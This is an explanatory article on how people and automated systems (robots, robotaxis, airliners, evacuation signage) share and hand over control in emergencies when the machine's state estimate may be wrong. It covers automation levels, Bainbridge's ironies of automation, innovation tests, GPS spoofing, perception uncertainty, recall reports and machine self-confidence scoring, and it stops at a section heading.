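# Sharing decisions between people and machines in emergencies when the machine cannot trust its own state estimate

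## What the problem is and who can take control

Automated vehicles, aircraft, robots and evacuation systems act on a state estimate, which is what the system has computed about its own condition and surroundings, such as position, speed, obstacles, smoke or crowd density. Research on shared control studies how people and these machines divide decisions and hand them to each other. Emergencies make this hard because the fire, power cut or collision that calls for a decision can also corrupt the estimate, and it leaves a person less time to help.

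In a hypothetical case, a wheeled robot is delivering medicines along a hospital corridor at one metre per second when smoke reduces its camera images to a grey blur. Its last good estimate put it nine metres short of a junction, with the corridor clear. The software can still estimate the robot's position from wheel sensors that measure distance, but the error grows with every metre, and it cannot distinguish an empty corridor from one with a patient on the floor. The robot may hit someone if it carries on, or block an escape route if it stops. It can request help, but that takes time and the network may be down. Slowing down helps only if another sensor can still detect an obstacle early enough for the robot to stop.

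In normal conditions, software called the nominal controller drives the robot. If that controller is no longer reliable, a simpler behaviour called a fallback replaces it. Here, the fallback might be to move slowly to the nearest wall and stop. Two people could also intervene. A nurse in the corridor can see the floor directly, as far as the smoke allows, but has never operated the robot and has patients to move. A remote operator in another building knows the robot well but sees the corridor only through its blinded cameras. The operator could offer remote assistance, answering questions or giving guidance while the robot keeps driving itself, or switch to remote driving and steer, brake and accelerate directly.

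A handover is any transfer of control or of a decision between a person and a machine, in either direction. Authority determines whose command takes effect when the two disagree. In *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, Tessier and Dehais (2012) say that one agent has authority over a resource with respect to another agent if it can control that resource to the other's detriment. By this definition, a robot whose brakes lock has authority over its own position, even if the hospital's rules give the nurse the right to move it.

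### What emergencies change

Designers build an automated system for a range of conditions. SAE International's standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), calls this range the operational design domain, which can include road type, weather, lighting and the presence of lane markings. Emergencies often fall outside it. One reason Tessier and Dehais give for keeping a human supervisor is that algorithms do only what their designers built them to do and cannot cope with unknown situations. Under J3016, the more automated driving systems are expected to monitor the limits of their own domain, but a monitor that works from a list of conditions will miss any condition left off the list.

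Emergencies also cause several things to fail at once, which makes backup sensors less useful. Engineers commonly add a second sensor in case the first fails. If two cameras each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given trip, and their failures are independent, both fail on about one trip in a million. But smoke blinds both cameras together, so the second one then adds almost nothing.

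The same thing can happen to a whole fleet. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to roughly a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. The Cyprus Mail reported that robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, stood at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask a remote worker to confirm. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also said the outage produced "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests, replies came late, and the delays added to the congestion. A single car's request may be sensible, but trouble arose because so many cars made one in the same hours. Waymo halted the service and resumed it a day later. It said the confirmation procedure dated from its early deployment and that the company was adapting it to the size of the fleet.

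Communication with the remote person may fail altogether. Tessier and Dehais use "neglect" to mean periods when the link is slow or the operator is absent or busy, and they argue that a machine needs some autonomy during them. At least one of the robot's options in the corridor must therefore work without a reply.

Time also limits who can take control. At one metre per second, the robot reaches the junction in nine seconds. If a remote operator needs fifteen seconds to open the video feed and make sense of it, the answer comes too late. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody hurries them but are less effective under time pressure.

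Doing nothing also does more harm in an emergency. A delivery robot that halts normally causes a late delivery, but during a fire it can block people trying to escape. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the San Francisco blackout "a shot across the bow" and said regulators should demand proof that robotaxi companies can handle an earthquake. In an earthquake, a street full of stopped cars could delay ambulances and fire engines.

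### The chain of decisions

The robot's predicament breaks down into a sequence of decisions, and the same sequence recurs in cars, aircraft and buildings.

First, the system or someone watching it has to notice that the state estimate is bad. The next step is to judge whether the machine can still do the task, because a bad estimate does not always rule it out. A robot that has lost its cameras may still manage a straight, empty corridor. Some systems compute this judgement as a quantity called machine self-confidence, which *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) derives from the machine's assessment of its own knowledge and abilities. If the machine's competence is in doubt, it can act cautiously by slowing down, keeping a wider margin or choosing actions it can undo. If caution is not enough, it falls back, which for a road vehicle usually means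 coming to a stable stop, called a minimal risk condition. It may also hand over control to a distant operator or, through a takeover request, to a person on board. Finally, someone has to decide when the nominal controller may resume.

J3016 gives an example in which a car drives itself while a person sits ready to take over. One of its radars fails, and the car can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. It issues a takeover request (J3016 calls this a "request to intervene") and keeps driving for several seconds, slowing down, while the person takes over. The example assumes that the fault is obvious and that the remaining sensors are good enough until the person responds, but either assumption can fail in an emergency.

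The order can change, since a very fast failure may force a fallback before there is time to judge competence. But an error in one step can still affect later ones. If the software never detects the bad estimate, none of the later steps starts. If it detects the problem and hands over, the remote operator may see the same wrong position on a map. Resuming can also go wrong. When the smoke clears and the cameras work again, the stored position may still include the error that built up in the meantime, and the nurse may have pushed the robot somewhere else.

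Evacuation guidance needs the same chain, but the machine only advises people, who move themselves. In a building, tunnel, station or ship, detectors feed an estimate of where the smoke and the crowds are, software picks routes, and dynamic signage (exit signs whose direction or message can change) displays them. The machine controls the signs, but it cannot slow a crowd the way it slows a wheel. It also has no equivalent of a stop, since a blank sign leaves people to pick their own route. It cannot easily undo an error either. If a sign has sent two hundred people towards a smoke-filled stair, reversing the arrow does not bring them back. Handover here means passing decisions to staff or firefighters, who still have to persuade the evacuees. Bainbridge noted that plant operators who follow a computer's advice react more slowly, and in a less integrated way, than operators who work out the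 actions themselves. Those operators were trained and worked at a console, unlike evacuees.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have tried for decades to describe the division of work between person and machine on a scale. The best-known attempt is by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology report on remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Deep water was dangerous for divers, and computers of the time could not do the work alone, so the question was how much to delegate to them. Sheridan and Verplank distinguished sharing control, where person and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where one hands the whole task to the other. A computer that shares control can lighten the operator's work or extend the operator's abilities. A computer that has been handed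 the task can back up the operator or replace them.

A ten-level scale describes how a person and a computer can share control. At the lowest level, the person decides and does everything. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, narrows them down, recommends one, and carries it out if the person approves. Above that, it acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time, and at the next level it acts first and informs the person afterwards. At the highest level, it decides everything and ignores the person. In an emergency, the timed veto may give the person only nominal control. If the veto window is five seconds and the person needs fifteen to understand the scene, the computer will act before they can judge whether to stop it.

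Tessier and Dehais object that the scale is abstract and leaves out both the machine's mission and the complexity of its environment. They also object that such scales give no rules for switching between levels. This is a serious gap for emergencies, where switching levels is the matter to be decided.

Later work tried to make the scale more useful. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a study of intermediate levels in a dynamic control task, as an alternative to the traditional practice of giving each task wholly to the person or the machine. The hope was that operators who stayed involved would understand the situation better and so perform better when they had to act. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) then split the single scale by function. A system gathers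 information, analyses it, selects an action and carries it out, and designers can automate each function to a different degree. The split helps with a bad state estimate, which arises in the first two functions. A remote operator may make every decision about the delivery robot and still steer it into a wall, because those decisions depend on information from the machine.

Researchers disagree about how well such models predict what people do. In an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that the models' predictions can conflict with what happens in real life. The levels are more useful for describing a design than for predicting how people will perform in it.

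Road vehicles have their own six-level scale, J3016, which SAE International first issued in 2014 and revised with the standards body ISO in 2021.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional | System | System | Person, on request |
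| 4, high | System | System | System, within its design domain |
| 5, full | System | System | System, wherever a typical driver could manage |

The step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters most in emergencies. A Level 3 car may be able to stop itself safely in some circumstances, such as when there is a clear hard shoulder, but it cannot guarantee this, so someone has to be ready to take over. At Level 4, everyone aboard can be asleep. The 2021 revision of the standard added the terms "remote assistance" and "remote driving", which an interview in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists among the more important changes. The wording may change again because ISO's twin document, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), is due for revision.

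The J3016 levels assign roles according to how the system is designed. The standard states explicitly that a driver who ignores the road with cruise control engaged still has the role of driver. A level therefore identifies who should take over, but not whether that person is able to.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge took up that question in 1983, in a short paper about process plants with examples from the flight deck. She argues that designers regard the operator as unreliable and so automate as much as possible. The operator is left to do the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, watch the automation, and take over when it fails. Operators therefore face the hardest cases without the practice they need, because the automation does the routine work that used to maintain their skills.

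Bainbridge argued that physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may now perform like a beginner, making the process swing around its target instead of moving it there smoothly with few actions. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, because people best recall what they use often. An operator who has not been controlling the process also lacks a picture of its present state. Manual operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to build that picture, but someone who has to act at once must rely on minimal information. Since a takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong, the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average, but is likely to be neither.

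Watching the automation is no easier. Vigilance studies have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Alarms can monitor the automation instead, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described the spread of jobs that give operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do".

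Her remedies depend on how fast the failure unfolds and how easily and cheaply the system can be stopped. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down and has to be stabilised. A failure that unfolds within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if nobody can build one and the consequences would be unacceptable, the plant should not exist. For slower failures, well-drilled manual responses can buy time, but they require frequent practice on a realistic simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training for such faults must teach general strategies. Because the most successful systems seldom need anyone to intervene, they may need the most spending on training.

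Bainbridge's paper reports no new experiment and reasons from earlier studies and industrial experience, but its argument has lasted. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three domains to find where the ironies persist. Bainbridge was writing about professionals whose employers could send them to a simulator. The owner of a Level 3 car may get no such training, and the nurse in the smoky corridor gets none, so the argument probably applies more strongly to them. It is weaker for a remote operator who answers requests all day, since Bainbridge allowed that frequent alarms keep operators in practice, although routine questions about parked vans are poor preparation for a city-wide blackout.

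Bainbridge also warned that automation can hide its own failure. A controller that keeps correcting for a drifting variable holds the readings steady, so the operator sees nothing wrong until the drift is beyond control. The delivery robot's wheel sensors could mislead a remote operator in a similar way, by moving a dot smoothly along the map while the real robot slides off course. She advised that automatic systems should "fail obviously" and should monitor the variables they control for unusual movements.

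## How a machine detects that its state estimate is wrong

Bainbridge advises watching for unusual movements but does not define what counts as unusual. A machine has access to the true state only through its sensors, so it can check its estimate only by comparing one source of information with another: a new measurement with a prediction, one satellite's signal with the others', or today's camera image with the images its software learned from. These checks rely on the two sources failing independently, and they can miss an error that affects both.

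### The Kalman filter and the innovation test

The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960, combines predictions and measurements into a running estimate. It also provides a way to check that estimate with almost no extra computation. Suppose the delivery robot leaves the corridor and crosses the hospital car park, where a satellite receiver gives it a position once a second. The filter repeats four steps.

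1. Predict. Starting from the last estimate, the software uses the wheel sensors to compute where the robot should be now. Wheels slip, so the uncertainty grows. In this example the variance, which is the average squared error that the filter's model implies, rises from 0.75 to 1 square metre on each axis.
2. Measure. The receiver reports a position. Its errors have a variance of 3 square metres on each axis.
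3. Compare. The software subtracts the predicted measurement from the actual one. Engineers call the difference the innovation.
4. Correct. The software moves the estimate part of the way towards the measurement. The fraction, or Kalman gain, is the predicted variance divided by the sum of the predicted and measurement variances. Here it is 1/(1 + 3), or a quarter. The correction brings the variance back down to 0.75.

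A filter that is working correctly still produces nonzero innovations, because the prediction and the measurement both contain errors. The expected covariance of the innovations, S, describes how large they should be. In general S = HPHᵀ + R, where P is the covariance of the prediction, R is the covariance of the measurement noise, and H is the matrix that converts a state into the measurement it should produce. The robot's receiver measures position directly, so S on each axis is the sum of the prediction and measurement variances, which is 4 square metres. An innovation of about 2 metres on either axis is therefore ordinary.

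The normalised innovation squared reduces all this to one number, νᵀS⁻¹ν, where ν is the innovation. Because S is diagonal here, the software squares each component of the innovation, divides each square by that component's variance and adds the results. If the filter's model is right and the errors are Gaussian, the number follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each measured quantity. It then averages 2, and stays below 5.99 for 95% of measurements and below 9.21 for 99%.

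Now suppose the receiver places the robot 5 metres further east and 3 metres further north than predicted. The statistic is 25/4 + 9/4 = 8.5, which fails the 95% test but passes the 99% test. A filter that is working correctly would produce a value this large about once in seventy measurements, or a little less than once a minute, so the reading is suspicious but does not prove that anything has broken.

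The threshold determines how often the robot raises a false alarm and how often it misses a real error. The table gives both rates for this example, calculated for a fault that suddenly shifts a reading by 5 or 10 metres.

| Threshold | False alarms per hour | 5-metre faults missed | 10-metre faults missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.99 (95% test) | 180 | 40% | 0.4% |
| 9.21 (99% test) | 36 | 64% | 1.8% |

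No threshold does well on the 5-metre fault, because an error of that size is not far outside the ordinary noise. Designers can cut false alarms by waiting for several failures in a row. Three consecutive failures of the 95% test would happen by chance about once every two hours, but waiting for them takes three seconds, and the robot travels three metres in that time.

A failed test also doesn't show whether the measurement or the prediction is wrong. If the wheels have slipped on wet paint, the measurement is right and the prediction is wrong, and a filter that rejects the measurement keeps its error. If the measurement is wrong, rejecting it works only for a while. Each time the software discards a reading, it predicts again without a correction, so P grows and S grows with it. A 10-metre displacement along one axis scores 25 at first. After about fifty seconds of rejections, the same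 displacement scores less than 5.99, and the filter accepts it. By then the gain has risen to about 0.8, so the estimate moves most of the way to the false position. Discarding measurements without raising an alarm therefore only postpones the error.

### Slow drift

A larger weakness of the innovation test is that it can miss errors that grow slowly. Suppose an attacker broadcasts counterfeit satellite signals (spoofing) that shift the robot's reported position by only 10 centimetres a second. Each second, the shift widens the gap between measurement and prediction by 0.1 metres and the filter closes a quarter of the gap, so the gap settles at 0.4 metres, where the two effects cancel. Because the ordinary noise is 2 metres, this gap raises the average statistic only from 2 to 2.04, and the 95% test fails on 5.3% of readings instead of 5%. After a hundred seconds, the estimate is nearly 10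 metres wrong. If the same error had arrived in one jump, either test would almost certainly have caught it. A sensor that drifts as it warms up can cause the same problem without an attack.

Averaging many innovations helps because the noise cancels, leaving any steady bias. But a bias of 0.4 metres takes about 225 readings to stand out at three standard deviations, and by then the robot is more than 22 metres from where its map shows it. If the spoofer halves the speed of the drift, the bias also halves and detection takes four times as many readings, so the error at detection doubles to 45 metres. The robot needs a reference that the spoofer does not control, such as a camera view of a lamp post whose position is on the map.

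### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

Integrity monitoring in aviation estimates how large an undetected position error could be and warns if that estimate exceeds a stated limit. This is a stricter test than checking whether a measurement looks odd.

A machine can check its state estimate when it has more measurements than it needs to compute it. A satellite navigation receiver has to solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. A fifth lets it check the result, because all five distances should agree on one position. If they do not, at least one is wrong. With a sixth, the receiver can leave out each satellite in turn and look for the set of five that agrees, which usually identifies the faulty satellite if there is only one.

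Three quantities then determine whether the crew may use the position. The alert limit is the largest error the operation can tolerate. The protection level is a bound on the actual error, which the receiver recomputes continuously from the positions of the satellites, a model of their errors and the faults its tests might miss. The integrity risk is the accepted probability that the error exceeds this bound without a timely warning. The operation can go ahead if the protection level is smaller than the alert limit. If it is larger, the position is unavailable for that operation, even if it happens to be accurate.

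For satellite-guided approaches that bring an airliner down to about 60 metres above the runway, international standards set a vertical alert limit of 35 metres and an integrity risk of about two in ten million per approach. Gaussian errors exceed 5.33 standard deviations about once in ten million times. If the vertical error has a standard deviation of 4 metres, the protection level for ordinary noise is about 21 metres, which is below the alert limit, so the approach is available. If poor satellite geometry raises the standard deviation to 7 metres, the protection level rises to 37 metres and the crew must use another kind of approach. The danger is that the true error exceeds the alert limit while the protection level is still below it, because the crew then gets no warning.

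The protection level calculation assumes that satellites mostly fail one at a time, or at least in ways the error model includes. A spoofer can forge all the signals so that they agree on a false position. The redundancy test then passes, and the protection level can be small while the real error is very large. Other instruments can also fail together from a shared cause, as when ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

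### Spoofed airliners

Airliners now encounter spoofing, the transmission of false satellite navigation signals, every day. *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised in July, distinguishes spoofing from jamming, which stops receivers from locking on to satellites at all. Crews generally notice jamming at once because systems lose their signal. They may take longer to notice spoofing, so EASA rates it as the greater safety risk. No cockpit alert distinguishes between the two.

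The false position spreads because so many systems share it. Aviation Week's *Spoofing* cites the final report of a working group on GPS spoofing, which found that the receiver accepts the false position as true and passes it to the rest of the aircraft, typically with a false date, time and altitude. According to a risk assessment by IATA, the airlines' trade association, terrain warning systems are among those that receive it. These systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground. If the false coordinates lie in front of a mountain, a recorded voice tells the crew to pull up, even though they are cruising at a safe height.

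EASA reports false pull-up alerts in cruise, descent, approach and landing. In these cases, a position error triggered an instruction that trained pilots obey quickly. Some of the alerts led to steep climbs that the crews had not coordinated with air traffic control. Terrain alerts also take priority over traffic alerts, which matters if the climb leads towards another aircraft.

The figures on frequency come from different counts. The US Federal Aviation Administration recorded almost a thousand spoofing cases a day worldwide in 2025, according to *Скачок самолета на тысячу миль* (2026), a summary of BBC reporting by the Latvian news site bb.lv. Finland logged 421 reports of interference in January and February 2026, compared with 1,704 in all of 2025, according to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026), which cites CNN. At that pace, Finland would log about 2,500 reports in 2026, although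 its figures are not limited to spoofing. *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits* (Hunt, 2026) gives an independent estimate from the Swiss researcher Benoit Figuet, whose tracking site finds about 900 flights affected by GPS interference each day.

These numbers do not form a single series. A Honeywell manager told Aviation Week that EASA had reported 6,000 spoofing events in 2024. A thousand a day would be roughly sixty times as many, and differences in region and counting method probably explain more of that gap than growth does. It is clearer that interference is increasing than by how much. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, reported that IATA put the rise in GPS signal-loss events between 2021 and 2024 at 220%. In its bulletin, EASA gives no count but concludes that the interference has become more intense and sophisticated, with more severe effects.

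Much of what EASA recommends to crews amounts to a manual innovation test. They should compare the satellite position with ground-based radio aids and satellite time with another clock. The symptoms listed on EASA's website include an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed. Each comparison uses a source that the spoofer has not affected. For the same reason, the agency wants operators flying into affected areas to make sure that the backup for an out-of-service system does not rely on satellites. It also warns that a misleading position can persist or reappear after the aircraft has left the area, even during the approach. One possible cause is that the navigation filter has incorporated false readings, since the symptoms also include drift in positions that combine satellite and inertial data.

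A crew that has heard many false terrain warnings over the Black Sea may hesitate at a true one in fog. Hunt reports that pilots sometimes have to silence the warnings, and that Ron Hay, president of the international federation of airline pilots' associations, fears pilots will lose trust in critical safety systems.

### Checks on learned perception

Unlike a satellite receiver, a neural network that finds people and obstacles in camera images usually has no model of its own errors. A typical classifier scores each of the categories its designers chose and scales the scores to add up to one. It does the same with a picture of dense smoke, even if it was never trained on smoke, and may still give "empty corridor" a score of 0.98. That score looks like the probability that the answer is right, but it can't be relied on as one. Even if 98% of such answers are right on ordinary images, the scores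 may be completely miscalibrated on unfamiliar ones.

When there is no second sensor for comparison, designers can use an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points. They treat disagreement among the networks as a warning. If four networks estimate the probability of an obstacle at 0.9 and a fifth estimates it at 0.2, the robot has a reason to slow down. The method guarantees nothing by itself, because it relies on the networks making different mistakes on unfamiliar images, and they are usually trained on the same data. If none of that data contained a fire hose half hidden by smoke, all five may miss the hose and classify the floor as clear.

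An out-of-distribution detector flags an image as unfamiliar when it lies too far from the training images, often measured by distances between the network's internal representations of them. Designers commonly set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary images pass. This controls the false-alarm rate as long as ordinary images continue to resemble those used to set the threshold. At ten images a second, a 5% rate still produces a false flag every two seconds on average. Designers cannot set a similar limit on the rate of misses, because images can be unusual in endless ways and nobody can sample them all. An unfamiliar image also doesn't necessarily cause an error. A new mural may set off the detector even though the robot can still see well. A thin haze may hide a patient's hand and still pass as ordinary.

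Conformal prediction gives a mathematical guarantee of how often a reported range will contain the true value. Suppose a network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle. Designers run it on 99 calibration images for which they know the true distance and record the size of each error. For 90% coverage, they take the 90th smallest error, because the rank is (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where n is the number of images. If that error is 1.2 metres and the network now estimates 8 metres, the software reports a range of 6.8 to 9.2 metres. Such ranges will contain the true distance at least 90% of the time.

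If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the network is poor or its errors aren't Gaussian, though a poor network will have wide ranges. The proof does require exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the calibration and new images would make no statistical difference.

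Emergencies break that requirement, and average coverage can hide how poorly the ranges perform in them. Suppose 1% of the calibration images show smoke and the ranges are wrong on every one of them. The software can still reach 90% coverage overall if its ranges are right on 90.9% of the clear images. If a fire then fills every image with smoke for an hour, coverage falls from 90% to zero for that hour. The theorem still holds, because it guarantees only average coverage across a mix of conditions like the one in the calibration images.

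If designers know how the new conditions differ from the old, they can partly correct the range by giving more weight to the calibration images that resemble the new conditions. This does not help if no such images exist. Adaptive versions of the method widen the range after each miss and can hold the long-run miss rate near its target even as conditions change. But they need the right answer soon after each prediction, and the emergency may end before the miss rate settles near its target.

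Successive images also resemble each other, so repeated looks add less information than they seem to. Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, address this problem for a robot that uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to infer which areas are unsafe. Their safety guarantee depends on an assumed probability that each new measurement will reveal an unsafe area, but they note that an area that is hard to detect at one moment is likely to be hard to detect at the next. Five looks that fail for the same reason provide no more information than one, as with the two cameras blinded by the same smoke. They therefore set aside a share of the risk for situations in which the model cannot detect the hazard at all, and lower the assumed probability in the rest. They report that in tests their system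 prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods that did not reason about context. The guarantee still requires the robot to identify an unsafe area before entering it.

*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods for cars and finds that researchers usually manage physical hazards with formal guarantees but rely heavily on empirical tests for out-of-distribution anomalies. Many fallback schemes assume that the software has already observed the fault or reliably inferred it. The review gives the example of a planner that treats another car's cut-in as settled once its probability passes 0.95, and points out that anything built on this depends on how well calibrated the probability is.

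### Wrong and confident

Companies describe such failures on public roads in their own reports to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The reports are useful for the sequence of events they describe, but they cannot be used to calculate a detection rate because they do not count the encounters that went well.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) covers 270 vehicles of Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. When another car slowly pulled out of a driveway and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would continue into the Zoox vehicle's lane. Above 40 miles an hour, a path planned on that prediction could leave too little time to avoid a collision. An empty Zoox robotaxi hit a car in Las Vegas in this way on 8 April 2025, without injuring anyone. If the software had predicted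 that the car might either continue or stay stopped, the planner would have had a reason to choose a path that was safe in either case.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) covers 105 Zoox vehicles whose software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. On 20 June, an empty vehicle encountered smoke thick enough to obscure a fire scene that nobody had cordoned off with cones. The vehicle drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed, and the first responders placed cones. The hard braking suggests that the software detected some hazard, but only after the vehicle had entered the scene.

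On the form, Zoox left blank the cause of the defect and any warning that can precede it. The form does not state what confidence the software had computed, so it documents a missed detection but does not prove that the software's confidence was high. Zoox found no other such event in its review and released updated software on 15 July. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported the recall a week after the top US auto-safety official complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles getting in the way of first responders.

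Cars that run the same software can repeat a mistake quickly. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes how seven of its cars drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. Part of the remedy treats doubt as a reason for caution, so the cars now slow down when they detect that they *may* be in a construction zone.

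Other checks are deliberately kept outside the main software. Zoox also recalled vehicles that could set off from a stop after losing track of a person lying right beside them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) mentions a separate, parallel system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff. This system works only after an impact, but it can detect a collision even if the tracker has lost the person, because it does not depend on the tracker.

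In the Waymo flood recall, the car's state estimate included the hazard, but the software did not stop the car. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 vehicles, describes how an empty car met deep floodwater on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit on 20 April 2026. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The water swept it into Salado Creek in San Antonio, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026).

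As an interim remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads at risk of flooding. Detection then depends on another source, which can be late. On 20 May an empty Waymo got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta, and the company halted service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*. Waymo said it used National Weather Service alerts to prepare its vehicles, but that rain fell so heavily and quickly that the car was stuck before any alert went out, according to Carscoops' *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Can’t Stop Diving Into Floods*. A passenger's account in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) sounds more like a missed detection. She said her Waymo drove into a flooded road at normal speed about fifteen minutes after getting stuck in a flooded church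 car park.

In early May a Waymo in Austin made the opposite error. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* reported that the car stopped in the road and blocked traffic, apparently because of water on the surface, while witnesses said drivers in the next lane got through without trouble. A rule to stop for any detected water would have kept the San Antonio car out of the creek, but would also have stopped more cars in shallow puddles.

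## How a machine judges whether it can still do the task

The Waymo that floodwater swept into a San Antonio creek had detected the water. It needed to judge correctly whether it could get across, and a better estimate of its own position would not have helped it do that. A machine's uncertainty about its state and its confidence in the task can vary separately. A mowing robot with a 20-metre position error can keep driving for a while without endangering anyone if it is in the middle of an empty fenced field 200 metres wide. A hospital robot may locate itself to the nearest centimetre and still be unable to reach its destination, because the trip takes six minutes and its battery will last three.

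Machine self-confidence is a system's estimate of how well it is likely to perform against a required standard, which a person has to set. The same robot may be competent to deliver linen within an hour but not blood within ten minutes.

### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Israelsen and colleagues credit the term "machine self-confidence" to Hutchins and colleagues, who had experts assign confidence values by hand. Israelsen and colleagues' framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, computes the values from numbers that planning software already produces. They developed it for software that describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. An algorithm called a solver turns this description into a policy, which assigns an action to each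 state.

The framework divides self-confidence into five factors:

- outcome assessment: how the likely results compare with the required standard
- solver quality: how good the policy is, given the time and computing power available to find it
- model quality: how well the description predicts what happens in reality
- alignment with the user's intent: how well the description captures what the user wants
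- past experience: how the system, or others like it, fared on similar tasks

Israelsen and colleagues work out calculations for outcome assessment and solver quality only.

### The outcome calculation

The software simulates the whole task many times under its current policy and records how each run ends. It scores each outcome on a scale, z, where larger values must mean better outcomes. For a robot with a 10-minute limit, z can be 10 minus the minutes taken, since arrival time itself increases as the outcome gets worse. Arriving after 6 minutes scores +4, arriving after 12 minutes scores −2, and the required standard, z*, is zero.

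The next step separates the outcomes that beat the standard from those that miss it, and weights each margin by its probability p(z):

- upper partial moment (UPM) = sum of (z − z*) × p(z) over outcomes above z*
- lower partial moment (LPM) = sum of (z* − z) × p(z) over outcomes below z*

For continuous outcomes, integrals over the probability density replace the sums. The measure of competence is the ratio UPM/LPM. Suppose that before a fault the robot takes 6 minutes to arrive with probability 0.7 and 12 minutes with probability 0.3. After the fault, it takes 6 minutes with probability 0.4 and 15 minutes with probability 0.6.

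| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Upper partial moment | 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 | 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 |
| Lower partial moment | 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 |
| Ratio | 4.67 | 0.53 |
| Score from −1 to 1 | 0.65 | −0.30 |

The ratio ranges from zero to infinity, so Israelsen and colleagues convert it to a score between −1 and 1 with the formula (UPMᵏ − LPMᵏ)/(UPMᵏ + LPMᵏ), where k sets the steepness. The table uses k = 1. A score of zero means the expected gains and losses balance.

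The score depends on how early or late the robot is, as well as how often, so it is not a probability. If the late trips after the fault took 12 minutes instead of 15, the score would be +0.14, although the robot would still be late on most trips. Where only the deadline matters, designers can instead divide the probability of success by the probability of failure. This Omega ratio falls from 2.33 to 0.67 in the example.

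Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that very different risks can also produce the same score. A robot that takes 6 minutes on 99 trips out of 100 and 95 minutes on the remaining one scores 0.65, the same as the robot before the fault. A hospital might accept the risk of that long delay when the robot is carrying linen, but not when it is carrying blood.

Trips that never end must also be given a value. Israelsen and colleagues suggest an arbitrarily large time, but this choice can determine the score. If the robot gets stuck on 2% of trips, recording each as 30 minutes adds 0.4 to the lower partial moment, while recording each as five hours adds 5.8. A variant of the calculation replaces minutes with ranked outcomes, such as "on time", "late" and "stuck". Designers then don't have to invent a time, but the ranking still fixes how much worse each outcome is than the one before it.

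The framework's test case is a truck that must deliver doughnuts across a road network before a motorcycle gang intercepts it. In 10,000 simulated runs on one network, the truck reached its goal slightly less often than the gang caught it, so the score was negative. The policy was optimal, so the difficulty came from the roads and the starting positions.

### Solver quality and the harder factors

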